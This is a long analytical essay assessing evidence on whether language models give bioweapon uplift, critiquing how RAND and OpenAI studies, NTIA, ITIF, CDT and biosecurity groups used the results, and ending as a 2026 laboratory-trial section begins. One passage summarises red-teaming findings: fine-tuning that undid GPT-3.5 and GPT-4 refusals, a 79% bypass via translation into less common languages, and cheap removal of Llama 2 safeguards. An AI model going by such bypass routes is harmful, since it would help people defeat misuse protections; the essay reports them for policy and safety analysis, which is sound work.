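Peppin and colleagues opened their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on people who warn of danger. The maxim may fit the claim that a chatbot will enable a pandemic. But uplift studies test something closer to the fairly ordinary claim that a novice learns more from a tool that answers follow-up questions than from a search engine.

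Kapoor and colleagues' recommendations leaned the same way. They wanted governments to fund research independent of developers, and to consider further intervention once that research had reduced the uncertainty, if it showed a large enough marginal risk. Until then, developers would be free to release models. This default is a choice that does not follow from the framework's six steps. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

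The case for that default starts with the harm restriction would do. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and scientists can't repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has retired. Rules that look neutral can also affect open developers most. A law making developers liable for whatever users generate, even with modified copies, would require them to control uses they can't see. Bommasani and colleagues expected several such proposals to burden open developers "without meaningfully reducing risk". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group where two of the framework's authors worked, told the US government in comments on open models that broad rules based on "speculative risks" could undermine democratic values (CDT, 2024).

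Governments can also strengthen defences at the later stages of an attack instead of restricting models, which would stop attackers whether or not they use AI. This may be the strongest argument for leaving weights unrestricted, because it holds whether the true uplift is large or small, provided the defences work and somebody pays for them.

Kapoor and colleagues admitted that the size of the economic benefits of open models is "largely undocumented", which leaves a gap in the argument about the economic costs of restriction. Someone who wants measured harm before restricting a model should be equally cautious about counting unmeasured benefits.

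The case against releasing weights by default rests on the fact that release can't be undone. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Waiting a year forgoes a year of benefits, while the consequences of a mistaken release continue indefinitely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, argued that tests done before release are also a reason for distrust, because people experimenting with the weights may unlock abilities that the developer missed and a model that first seemed harmless may not stay that way. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should treat warning signs as serious at a lower level of capability than developers of closed models.

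Irreversibility alone isn't a sufficient case against releasing a model's weights, since releasing a harmless model is irreversible too. There must also be some reason to think the model might be dangerous, and the case is weaker if equally capable weights are already available. OpenAI took a middle course in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared would produce disinformation. It released four versions of increasing size between February and November and reported finding no evidence of misuse during that time. This let OpenAI look for harm from the smaller versions before it published the largest, though critics can call the nine months a needless delay.

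Asking for more research first can favor one side. NTIA called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits of open models "extremely difficult", and if nobody can measure them well for years, whoever bears the burden of proof loses in the meantime.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell offer a way to narrow the disagreement by separating substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report the results. They argue that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. In the case of Claude 3, Anthropic had already run the comparison, and readers would have known what "minor uplift" meant if the company had been required to publish the sample size and confidence interval.

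They consider the burden of such rules light, but some of their 15 proposals suit open developers badly. One would have developers monitor and report on how people use a model after release, which they can't do for copies running on other people's computers. Assessments before release avoid that problem. Peppin and colleagues, Casper among them, had objected to mandating assessments that lack rigour. A rule that specified an internet-only control group and full reporting of the results would largely meet that objection.

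## 2024: how advocates and policymakers used the null results

Between January and July 2024, a congressional commission, a think tank, several advocacy and research groups and a US government agency used the RAND and OpenAI results to argue about policy. Most described at least part of the evidence correctly, but many left out caveats and a few misstated the findings. Each side of the debate made at least one of these mistakes.

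### The commission's white paper

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) advises the US Congress on biotechnology and defence. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a two-page paper that its staff wrote for policymakers in January, centres on the claim that "at this time" language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". The staff's reason was that models offer no new information, and no guidance on laboratory experiments, beyond what is already on the internet.

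The sentence's first footnote cites a *Foreign Policy* article from November 2023, before anyone in this debate had published a controlled study. Its only other footnote cites RAND's final report, which came out on 25 January, so the staff had at most a week with the published version. RAND's 12 team plans are therefore the only controlled evidence cited for the sentence.

RAND's results support part of the commission staff's statement, since Mouton and colleagues had suggested that models "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning. But the staff wrote about creating a weapon, while RAND had asked people to write plans and had not tested guidance on laboratory work. The staff also left out the size of the study, the models' refusals, and RAND's warning that the results could not disprove the existence of risk. The word "significantly" is unfortunate because someone who knows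 the study may read it as a statistical term, while everyone else will read it as "by much".

The rest of the paper is more careful. The staff admitted that "few empirical studies" measure the actual risk, and they urged developers to think about guardrails before models became more sophisticated. They also noted that the paper did not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. (They did not discuss open weights.)

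A table in the paper sorts the risks by the user's skill. For amateurs using a chatbot, the listed risk is that they might wrongly believe they had learned everything they needed. For experts using language models, the entry reads "None of concern currently". In OpenAI's study, published at about the same time, experts with a model that didn't refuse gained more than students did. The difference was not significant after correction, but it makes ruling out risks from experts questionable.

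### ITIF's expert about-face

In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, told policymakers that experts had changed their minds about AI and bioterrorism. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* relied on three texts to contrast the warnings of 2023, when experts supposedly said chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", with a new consensus that models add no significant capability. ITIF called this change an "about-face" and concluded that banning open-source models would have been "a severe overreaction".

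The first was RAND's report, which ITIF said had concluded that current models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh had quoted the same words a month earlier, and they resemble RAND's blunter publicity rather than the report. RAND is partly to blame, since a writer ought to be able to trust an institution's account of its own study. But ITIF attributed the words to the report, and anyone who checked them there would also have found the caveats.

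ITIF described OpenAI's study better, repeating its phrase about "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But ITIF left out the footnote about total accuracy and OpenAI's concern that the unrestricted model might help experts find dangerous information. It also cited a study that reported a small, inconclusive gain to support the claim that there was no significant gain.

ITIF quoted the central sentence of the commission's white paper but omitted the words "At this time". The omission matters because ITIF's article is about whether governments should have regulated in advance, whereas the commission's staff limited their reassurance to the present and recommended early guardrails in the same section. ITIF also described the paper as a report from "a congressionally mandated commission", without mentioning that it was a staff paper.

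ITIF's argument against limits on open release counted RAND's evidence twice. ITIF wrote that OpenAI's study "supports the assessment" of the commission, so a reader would count RAND, OpenAI and the commission as three expert bodies that had reached the same view. But the commission's staff had run no experiment. They contributed their own judgement, with input from expert commissioners, and took their evidence from RAND. The evidence therefore came from two experiments, and Gryphon Scientific had helped with both. In 2023, 1a3orn had found a similar problem in a paper favouring such limits, where several footnotes led back to one classroom exercise.

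The article also offers little evidence that anyone reversed their position. RAND's tone did change between October and January, but in October it had not yet compared the two groups. The others who had spoken out early were the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the heads of two AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about the next few years, so a test of 2023 models could not prove him wrong by April 2024. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for regulating models that could help create new biological agents, which is compatible with finding that GPT-4 was not yet one of them.

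ITIF had a point about some of the early rhetoric. Hendrycks and colleagues had written in 2023 as if ChatGPT could already give step-by-step instructions for making the deadliest pathogens. RAND's teams spent weeks with two language models, and no team produced a plan that the experts rated satisfactory. That result counts against the claim that chatbots had already made bioterrorism easy, but it is weak evidence about what a later model would do.

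The think tank's position did not depend on the new studies. It published a declaration in favour of open AI in September 2023. In March 2024, a month before the article, Castro (2024), a vice president of ITIF, urged the US government not to restrict open models and cited no uplift study. He compared open models to strong encryption, which the government tried to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The government investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had published a free encryption program, but later dropped the case. Castro argued that the restrictions hurt American companies without stopping bad actors from getting encryption. He expected restrictions on open models to have the same effects, because developers abroad would keep releasing them.

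This argument would hold even if a trial found large uplift, as long as someone else would release an equally capable model. That condition is the argument's weak point, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models. Castro also asked the government to focus its research on cases where open models help people with dangerous tasks much more than closed ones do. Neither RAND nor OpenAI had made that comparison.

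### The biosecurity groups' reply to the commission

On 9 April 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology programme wrote to the commission. ITIF had quoted the Nuclear Threat Initiative as an example of the early alarm that experts had since abandoned, but the initiative's biology programme was asking for compulsory safety tests in the same month.

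*Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) asked for mandatory evaluations of highly capable models before deployment. At a minimum, these would check whether a model could help someone bring back an extinct virus with pandemic potential or create a new one, and developers would have to reduce any such risk they found. The letter also called for an independent body to work out how to keep such risks "from becoming fully open-source". It acknowledged that it was unclear whether any US agency had the authority to audit a company's tests, or to act if a model failed them.

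They did not dispute the commission's reassuring sentence, but that is weak evidence that they agreed with it. They were replying to an interim report from December 2023 and to a different white paper, on policy options, and most of the letter praises the commission's proposals and asks for stricter versions. They could also have accepted that models add little risk "at this time" and still wanted to test the next one before its developer releases it.

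The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and three other organisations argued for mandatory testing on the grounds that a pandemic would be severe. They did not misstate the RAND or OpenAI study, because they cited neither, but this was also an omission. Less than two weeks earlier, the Center had told another part of the government that people with models had not done significantly better than people with search engines. The commission would have been better informed if the four groups had repeated this finding and explained why they still wanted mandatory testing.

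### Two readings of the same studies

That earlier statement was part of a public consultation. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to seek the public's views on open weights and report back to him. NTIA, the Commerce agency that ran the consultation, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332.

The first example the president's order gave of a dangerous model was one that substantially lowered the barriers to non-experts making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People on both sides cited the two controlled studies, although neither had properly tested whether a model without safeguards would do this. RAND's inexperienced teams had no equally inexperienced team to compare with, and OpenAI's students used a version of GPT-4 that could refuse requests.

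The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which opposed broad restrictions, used the null results to argue that nobody had clearly demonstrated a marginal risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) calls them "cold comfort".

| | CDT | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
|---|---|---|
| What the two studies found | Models gave information "essentially similar" to what is on the internet | People with models were "not statistically significantly better" at planning attacks |
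| OpenAI's gains | On "only two of the five metrics" | Experts more accurate on "all five metrics" |
| Size of the studies | Not mentioned | "Small" |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned in connection with the studies | Notes that one study used a model without them |
| What the government should do | Not restrict access broadly without clearer evidence | Plan for dangerous open models and consider narrow export controls |

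Both counts of OpenAI's metrics come from real results. OpenAI used five metrics on each of five tasks. Participants with GPT-4 gained on average in accuracy and completeness, with no clear difference in innovation, time or difficulty, so CDT's count of two is right. The experts with GPT-4 were also more accurate on average in all five tasks, which is the result the Johns Hopkins center cited, but it called the tasks "metrics". The mistake is small, but a reader could conclude from it that GPT-4 had helped experts in every way OpenAI measured.

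CDT quoted RAND accurately and reported that OpenAI's gains were not statistically significant. But it introduced the two studies as having "demonstrated" that models offer nothing important beyond the internet, which neither study could demonstrate. Its statement that each study had "concluded" this is a fair summary of RAND's view of the models' outputs, but not of OpenAI's view, given OpenAI's concern about experts. CDT also described OpenAI's participants as role-playing teams, when they had worked alone.

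CDT's boldest step was to extend the two null results in biology to chemical and nuclear weapons. It noted that there was no comparable public research on those risks, but called it "reasonable to assume" that tests in those fields would come out the same way.

CDT had better arguments that did not depend on the null results. One was that safeguards on closed models were fragile too. Researchers had largely undone GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service on fewer than 100 harmful examples. Others had done the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples, and a third group had gotten past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating requests into less widely used languages. These findings bear directly on whether open-weight models are riskier than closed ones. CDT also acknowledged the limits of this argument. When people used Microsoft's image generator to make fake sexual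 images of Taylor Swift, Microsoft could change its filters, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

CDT also argued that the main obstacles to a biological attack are materials and logistics. It noted that experts at a meeting had made six policy proposals, published in a report by the biosecurity group Helena, and that only one was about limiting what language models reveal. Seger and colleagues had cited Helena's statement in 2023 as evidence of the risk from models. Both uses are legitimate, since a group can believe that a risk is real and that other measures are the best defences against it.

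The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more open about the evidence against its position. It correctly cited the Llama 2 hackathon as showing that removing a model's safeguards costs about $200, and noted that the hackathon's researchers had not compared the model with the internet. It conceded slightly more than it had to by writing that public information suggests current models "do not substantially assist in bioweapons planning today", which the studies were too small to establish.

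It then gave three reasons for concern about later models. Models were improving quickly. Nobody had measured how much a model would help if someone trained it on relevant data or combined it with specialised biological design tools. Automation was also reducing the need for laboratory skill. The second reason shows only that the risk was unknown, but it is particularly relevant to open weights because anyone who downloads a model can train it further. The center cited Evo, an open biological design tool. For safety, its developers had excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, including humans, from its training data. Within a month of its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

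The center supported its first reason by citing the experts' higher accuracy, while acknowledging that the gains were not statistically significant. It is fair to treat such weak evidence as a hint. But if non-significant differences are worth considering, the center should also have mentioned that RAND's teams with models scored slightly lower overall than the teams without them.

A third submission (Stanford HAI, 2024) came from 21 academics and other researchers, including Kapoor and Bommasani. They repeated the conclusion from their marginal-risk framework that the evidence on biology was not persuasive, but did not cite RAND or OpenAI. They told the government that it had too little evidence for a "decisive recommendation", and asked it to fund more research and consider requiring developers to disclose more. This is mostly an accurate use of their own work, but they went beyond it in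 complaining that some poorly evidenced risks had received "disproportionate policy attention". That judgment requires some idea of how large the risks are, and they had just argued that this was unknown.

### What NTIA wrote about biological risk

In July 2024, NTIA published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with public information on the internet.

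No study supported a claim that broad. RAND had tested two models from 2023, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4. Anthropic had reported a minor uplift from Claude 3, but without enough detail to judge it. "These tasks" also covered chemical and nuclear weapons, and CDT had told the agency that there was no comparable public research on those. The sentence's footnote cites no supporting study, only "one counterpoint", Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

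A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had written that it "remains unclear" how the information available from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. For that sentence, it cited RAND, and the sentence is a fair reading of what RAND's study could show about open weights. The two statements can't both be right, because nobody can know that open models offer no uplift without knowing how they compare with a search engine. Advocates and critics of open release could each accurately quote a sentence from this section to support their position.

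RAND's was the only uplift study that NTIA cited in the section, and some of the citations do not match the text well. One is attached to a passage about models acting as chemistry experts and people fine-tuning open models on specialised data, although RAND tested neither. Another is attached to the reasonable remark that earlier evaluations may not cover all available models. *Public Safety*, the web version of the chapter, also cites RAND for the point that making a weapon takes expertise and laboratory equipment, but in the PDF the same footnote cites a paper about AlphaFold. The section does not mention OpenAI's study, a larger experiment that found a possible gain for experts.

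NTIA also reported that commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right way to analyse the problem, and its footnote quoted GitHub and the Johns Hopkins center, among others. The quotations are accurate, but the two organisations disagreed about what to do before anyone had measured marginal risk. GitHub argued that the evidence did not justify restrictions, while the Johns Hopkins center wanted the government to prepare for future models that might justify them.

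### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA's recommendation was more cautious than its sentence about uplift. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to watch for specific risks and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. NTIA judged the evidence "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

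The agency gave weight to uncertainty in both directions and to the benefits of open models for competition, research and privacy. It did not rely on its claim that no current model offers uplift, which would have been a simpler reason, at least for biology. It also warned that tests of released models provide relatively little information about the marginal risks of future ones. It is therefore wrong to cite the report either as a finding that open weights are safe or as a warning that they are dangerous.

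NTIA divided the monitoring into three steps. First, the government would collect evidence by supporting research and encouraging audits and disclosures, which it could make compulsory "if appropriate". Officials would then compare the evidence with thresholds for action. Finally, they would restrict access or take other measures if a model crossed a threshold. The biosecurity groups had asked the commission for mandatory tests from the start.

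The plan's main weakness, which the agency acknowledged, was that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the developer had released it, when restriction would achieve little. The agency therefore proposed using the best closed models as an early warning, assuming that open models would reach similar capabilities within months or years.

How well this works depends on the length of the delay, which the commenters disagreed about. NTIA quoted one estimate of about a year and a half and another of six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the delay had fallen from about 28 months for a model comparable to GPT-2 to between eight and ten months for models that rivalled GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate. A government with 18 months' warning might have time to commission a controlled trial of a new closed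 model, read the results and make a rule before an open-weight developer caught up, but six months would probably be too short.

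## 2025: whether results from older models still apply

Work on the first *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January 2025, OpenAI shared early results for o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note saying that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks. He wrote that there was as yet no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks from o3.

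The evidence on biological misuse was older. RAND and OpenAI had run their controlled studies on models from 2023. When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2024, they supported their conclusion with the biotechnology commission's sentence about what models could do "at this time", which its staff had written eleven months earlier. Academic papers commonly rely on older models too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of more than 12,000 papers that tested AI models, found that the model tested scored a median of about 10 points below the best one on an index that combines many tests. That gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on the index.

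### The Virology Capabilities Test

In spring 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the questions, and tried to choose ones a web search would not answer. The test covers methods that could serve either good or harmful research, but leaves out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

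According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When compared with each virologist on the questions in that person's specialty, o3 beat 94% of them.

The experts' low average partly reflects strict marking. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the correct statements and none of the wrong ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time. Someone who judged each one correctly 85% of the time would get it right about 44% of the time. So o3 could have twice the experts' score without knowing twice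 as much.

Models have improved since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0% and did better than every expert who had taken the test.

The test's makers recommended keeping such skills out of publicly available models and giving access only to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. Nobody can check who runs a downloaded model, so for open-weight models, the recommendation means either removing these skills before release or not releasing the model.

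### Why a score is not uplift

The Virology Capabilities Test could not measure uplift, because experts answered some of the questions without a model's help and models answered the questions separately. Each question also described a problem clearly enough for a specialist to diagnose it, whereas a novice in a laboratory would have to notice the problem, describe it accurately, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

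The test weakens the claim that models only repeat what is already online, because experts with a search engine did worse than o3 without one, at least on these questions. In 2023, 1a3orn had asked for evidence that models can provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and this is some of the best available. But the test doesn't show how much of that information a novice could use.

TIME went further in its report on the test, writing that nonexperts could use the models to create catastrophic weapons. This may be true, but the test did not measure it directly, since no nonexperts took part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test more carefully, as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

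Ho and Berg thought this was the most informative of the three biology tests that developers used most often. Still, they argued that while a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, a good result is "highly ambiguous". Until about 2025, developers could reassure people by pointing out that their models did worse than experts. They could no longer do so after the new scores, but those scores didn't measure how dangerous the models were.

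Sceptics also objected that laboratory work requires manual skill and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory. Written tests could not answer either objection. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overstated the importance of manual skill, because virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. But they thought only trials with physical laboratory work could settle the matter.

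Developers also revised their own assessments. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites this decision, and a similar change of view at OpenAI, to argue that Peppin and colleagues' review was out of date within months. That is a fair criticism of anyone who still cites the review as describing current models. But the post also states that an Anthropic trial, in which access to the model multiplied people's scores by 2.53, was enough to trigger the safeguards. That result was below Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" in the trial, which was a factor of five, and Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary.

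### Brent and McKelvey's dialogues with models

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that earlier assessments had been too reassuring. They posted the paper in June, and RAND published a final version in December. They held dialogues with three models from 2024: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a known virus in a laboratory, and concluded that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

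Brent and McKelvey's argument depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into words. Sceptics had treated it as a barrier that a chatbot could not lower. Brent and McKelvey replied that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which a model can describe in words. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training, relied on online sources and solved unexpected problems. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, reports that they considered his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

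The example is evidence that an amateur can sometimes succeed without training, though we can infer little from one success about how many others tried and failed. It also fits poorly with the paper's title, because the man had no language model. If determined amateurs can learn difficult technical work from the internet alone, the baseline is higher than sceptics assumed, so a model can add less.

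Neither the paper's abstract nor RAND's summary mentions a control group or novices trying to follow the guidance, and dialogues between researchers and a model cannot supply a control group. Even without these, a few accurate transcripts are enough to rebut the claim that models cannot put laboratory know-how into words. But supporting the title's claim that models *increase* the risk requires a comparison with what the same users could have done without them.

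Other tests suggest that Llama 3.1 405B had weaknesses as an adviser. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. QwQ-32B, a much smaller open-weight model that reasons before answering, scored 21.6%, and the other open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 405B, scored below 20%. A model that can describe a procedure correctly may still be poor at working out why someone's attempt at it failed.

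Critics of the 2023 studies had complained mainly that the studies lacked a control group. Some defenders agreed. In the discussion of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one called a control group "vital for good science" but thought the evidence was enough to justify temporary regulation.

Brent and McKelvey seem to have had a gentler reception. The commentary on tacit knowledge praised their discussion of the concept, explicitly left aside their methods and results, and did not raise the question of a control group. Some researchers also pay little attention to method when they cite conflicting evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one finding that the literature did not support a significant increase in risk and another that recent models can provide significant guidance, but does not compare the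 methods behind them.

These few responses are not enough to establish a double standard. By mid-2025, developers were giving similar warnings about their own models, which made the paper's conclusion less surprising and more plausible than it would have been in 2023. But those warnings do not make up for the lack of an internet-only group. Anyone who rejected the Llama 2 hackathon's uplift claims for that reason should have the same reservation about this paper.

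### What expires and what lasts

A null result applies to the model, tools, safeguards and users that were tested, and may not hold when any of these changes. OpenAI switched off browsing for its GPT-4 study, but newer models can search the web and run code. Participants in RAND's study struggled with refusals, which users of an open-weight model could remove. Users also get better with practice. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model most useful.

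Newer models do not always give an attacker more help, because safeguards change too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous biology questions, while the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half. An old study of a poorly protected closed model may therefore overstate what an ordinary customer can get from its successor, though it could still understate what people can get from a newer open-weight model.

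Evidence of uplift from an open-weight model stays applicable for longer than a null result. If a trial showed that a model from 2024 helped novices, people could still download the same file and get the same help. The marginal risk could fall if other tools became as useful or defences improved, but the uplift compared with internet access would remain.

Physical obstacles also change slowly. A better chatbot does not supply materials or a laboratory, though automation may reduce the skill needed to use them. The methods of older studies remain usable too. Researchers can give RAND's planning task to people using a newer model and have experts score the plans in the same way.

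The performance of an internet-only group is useful for years because it shows how hard the task is without a model. But researchers need to check it again from time to time, because a control group that sees AI-written answers in its search results is no longer using the internet as it was in 2023.

### The lag between closed and open models

Tests of closed models can give early warning about the open-weight models that follow, as NTIA had proposed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published its controlled study in January 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. If the two models were about equally capable, the study gave governments about six months' notice of what people would be able to download. The experts' results are a better basis for that forecast than the students', because only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests.

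The comparison between the models is reasonable but rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126 on its general index, with an uncertainty range from about 122 to 134. Among open-weight models released in 2024, Mixtral 8x22B, from April, scores 121, and DeepSeek-V3, from December, scores 133. Llama 3.1 405B was released between the two. But models with similar general scores can differ in their biology capabilities, so similar scores don't establish that they would produce the same uplift.

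Epoch's newest estimate, published in May 2026, is that open-weight models lag closed models by four months in general capability. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This definition of catching up is generous, and the lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score.

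The lag did not necessarily fall from 16 months to four, because the first figure is the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, while the second is an average based on a statistical test. Using nearly the same method as for the four-month average, Epoch had estimated an average lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes both releases. An earlier Epoch report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

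More recent estimates cover cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of AI in software security, gives about eight months on benchmarks and notes that other evaluators report less. None of these figures measures biological uplift.

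Epoch warns that its own figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best closed models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the lag between releases is different from the time a particular group, such as a terrorist group, needs to switch to a new model or carry out an attack.

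Even so, a short lag leaves little time for testing. If an open-weight equivalent of GPT-4 had appeared after four months, people could have downloaded it in July 2023, half a year before OpenAI published its study. Righetti reports that a large laboratory trial he worked on in 2025 took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four new leading models while it was running.

Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for releases in between. If a trial then finds a problem with a closed model, the developer can tighten its safeguards. He warns that this plan does not work for irreversible releases, such as open weights. For those, the developer has to run the trial before release or use a closed model as a stand-in for the one it wants to release.

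### Many small steps

Comparing each release only with the one before it can also hide a gradual rise in risk. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called this a "boiling frog" scenario and warned that it could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous model.

Trials can miss such a rise. Suppose that 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and that each of five successive models raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, reaching 40% with the fifth. A trial with 82 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the full difference between the internet and the fifth model. If researchers instead used groups of the same size to compare each model with its predecessor, they would have less than a 10% chance of detecting each increase, and could easily publish five null results while the success rate doubled.

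Comparing a new model with the previous one is still useful for deciding whether one more release adds uplift, but it cannot show how far total uplift has risen. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping an internet-only group in every trial.

The warning describes a possibility and does not establish that the risk is rising. Success might level off once a model has given a novice all the advice they can use, because the remaining obstacles are physical. The report also noted that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve and uplift grows. Anyone who predicts a dangerous accumulation should therefore say which step of an attack is getting easier, and by how much.

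Peppin and colleagues similarly wanted researchers to build better models of how access to information leads to real harm, and to test that link, before governments made policies to address it. They were right that a forecast of danger needs evidence, but so does a forecast that models will remain harmless. A null result from 2023 gives weaker support for that second forecast with every more capable release.

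### From test results to risk estimates

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) estimates how a given trial result would change the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic. The report does not cover states or larger organisations.

Righetti defined two thresholds. The first is met if a randomised trial shows that a model enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus of a certain complexity. The second is met if models help people write attack plans that an expert panel like RAND's would rate "satisfactory", a level that none of the plans in RAND's 2024 study reached.

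He then divided the path to an epidemic into six quantities: how many people there are of each type, what share could make the virus, what share would still be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimated these from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. The main figures are:

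| | Baseline | If models cross both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Graduates who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Attacks that become epidemics | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
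| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Righetti ran simulations across a range of values for each quantity, so multiplying the rounded inputs does not give his exact results. Of the first four rows, a trial with graduates would directly measure only the second. The changes in the other three are judgements, and some greatly affect the result. For people without a biology PhD, he assumed that better models would double the share who try. With his rounded inputs, leaving that share unchanged would cut the increase in risk roughly in half.

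A score on the Virology Capabilities Test, such as o3's 43.8%, can't be used in this calculation until someone finds out how much a model with that score improves people's success in the laboratory. A small trial would not help much either. Righetti counts about 20 million science and engineering graduates, so if an additional 10% of them could make the virus, that would be 2 million more people. If a trial's confidence interval ran from −5 to +45 percentage points, the data would be compatible with anything from no increase to 9 million more people.

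Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's figures. This gives his estimates some support, but the reviewers had read his analysis, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Righetti himself points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions using similar models.

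The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. An advocate of open release who thinks the estimate is too high can say whether they dispute the trial result, the number of would-be attackers or the chance of an epidemic. Righetti's estimates assume no further mitigations, so a closed model's developer could argue that its filters and account checks bring the risk well below 1.0%. The developer of an open-weight model could not count on safeguards that users can remove.

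## 2026: the laboratory trial with 153 novices and its two readings

Righetti's calculation depended on how much a model improves a novice's success in the laboratory, which nobody had measured on a large scale. He also helped to run a trial that measured it. In the summer of 2025, the American nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work. Half had only the internet, and half also had the latest AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four people with models finished the main tasks, compared with five without.

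### Eight weeks in a laboratory

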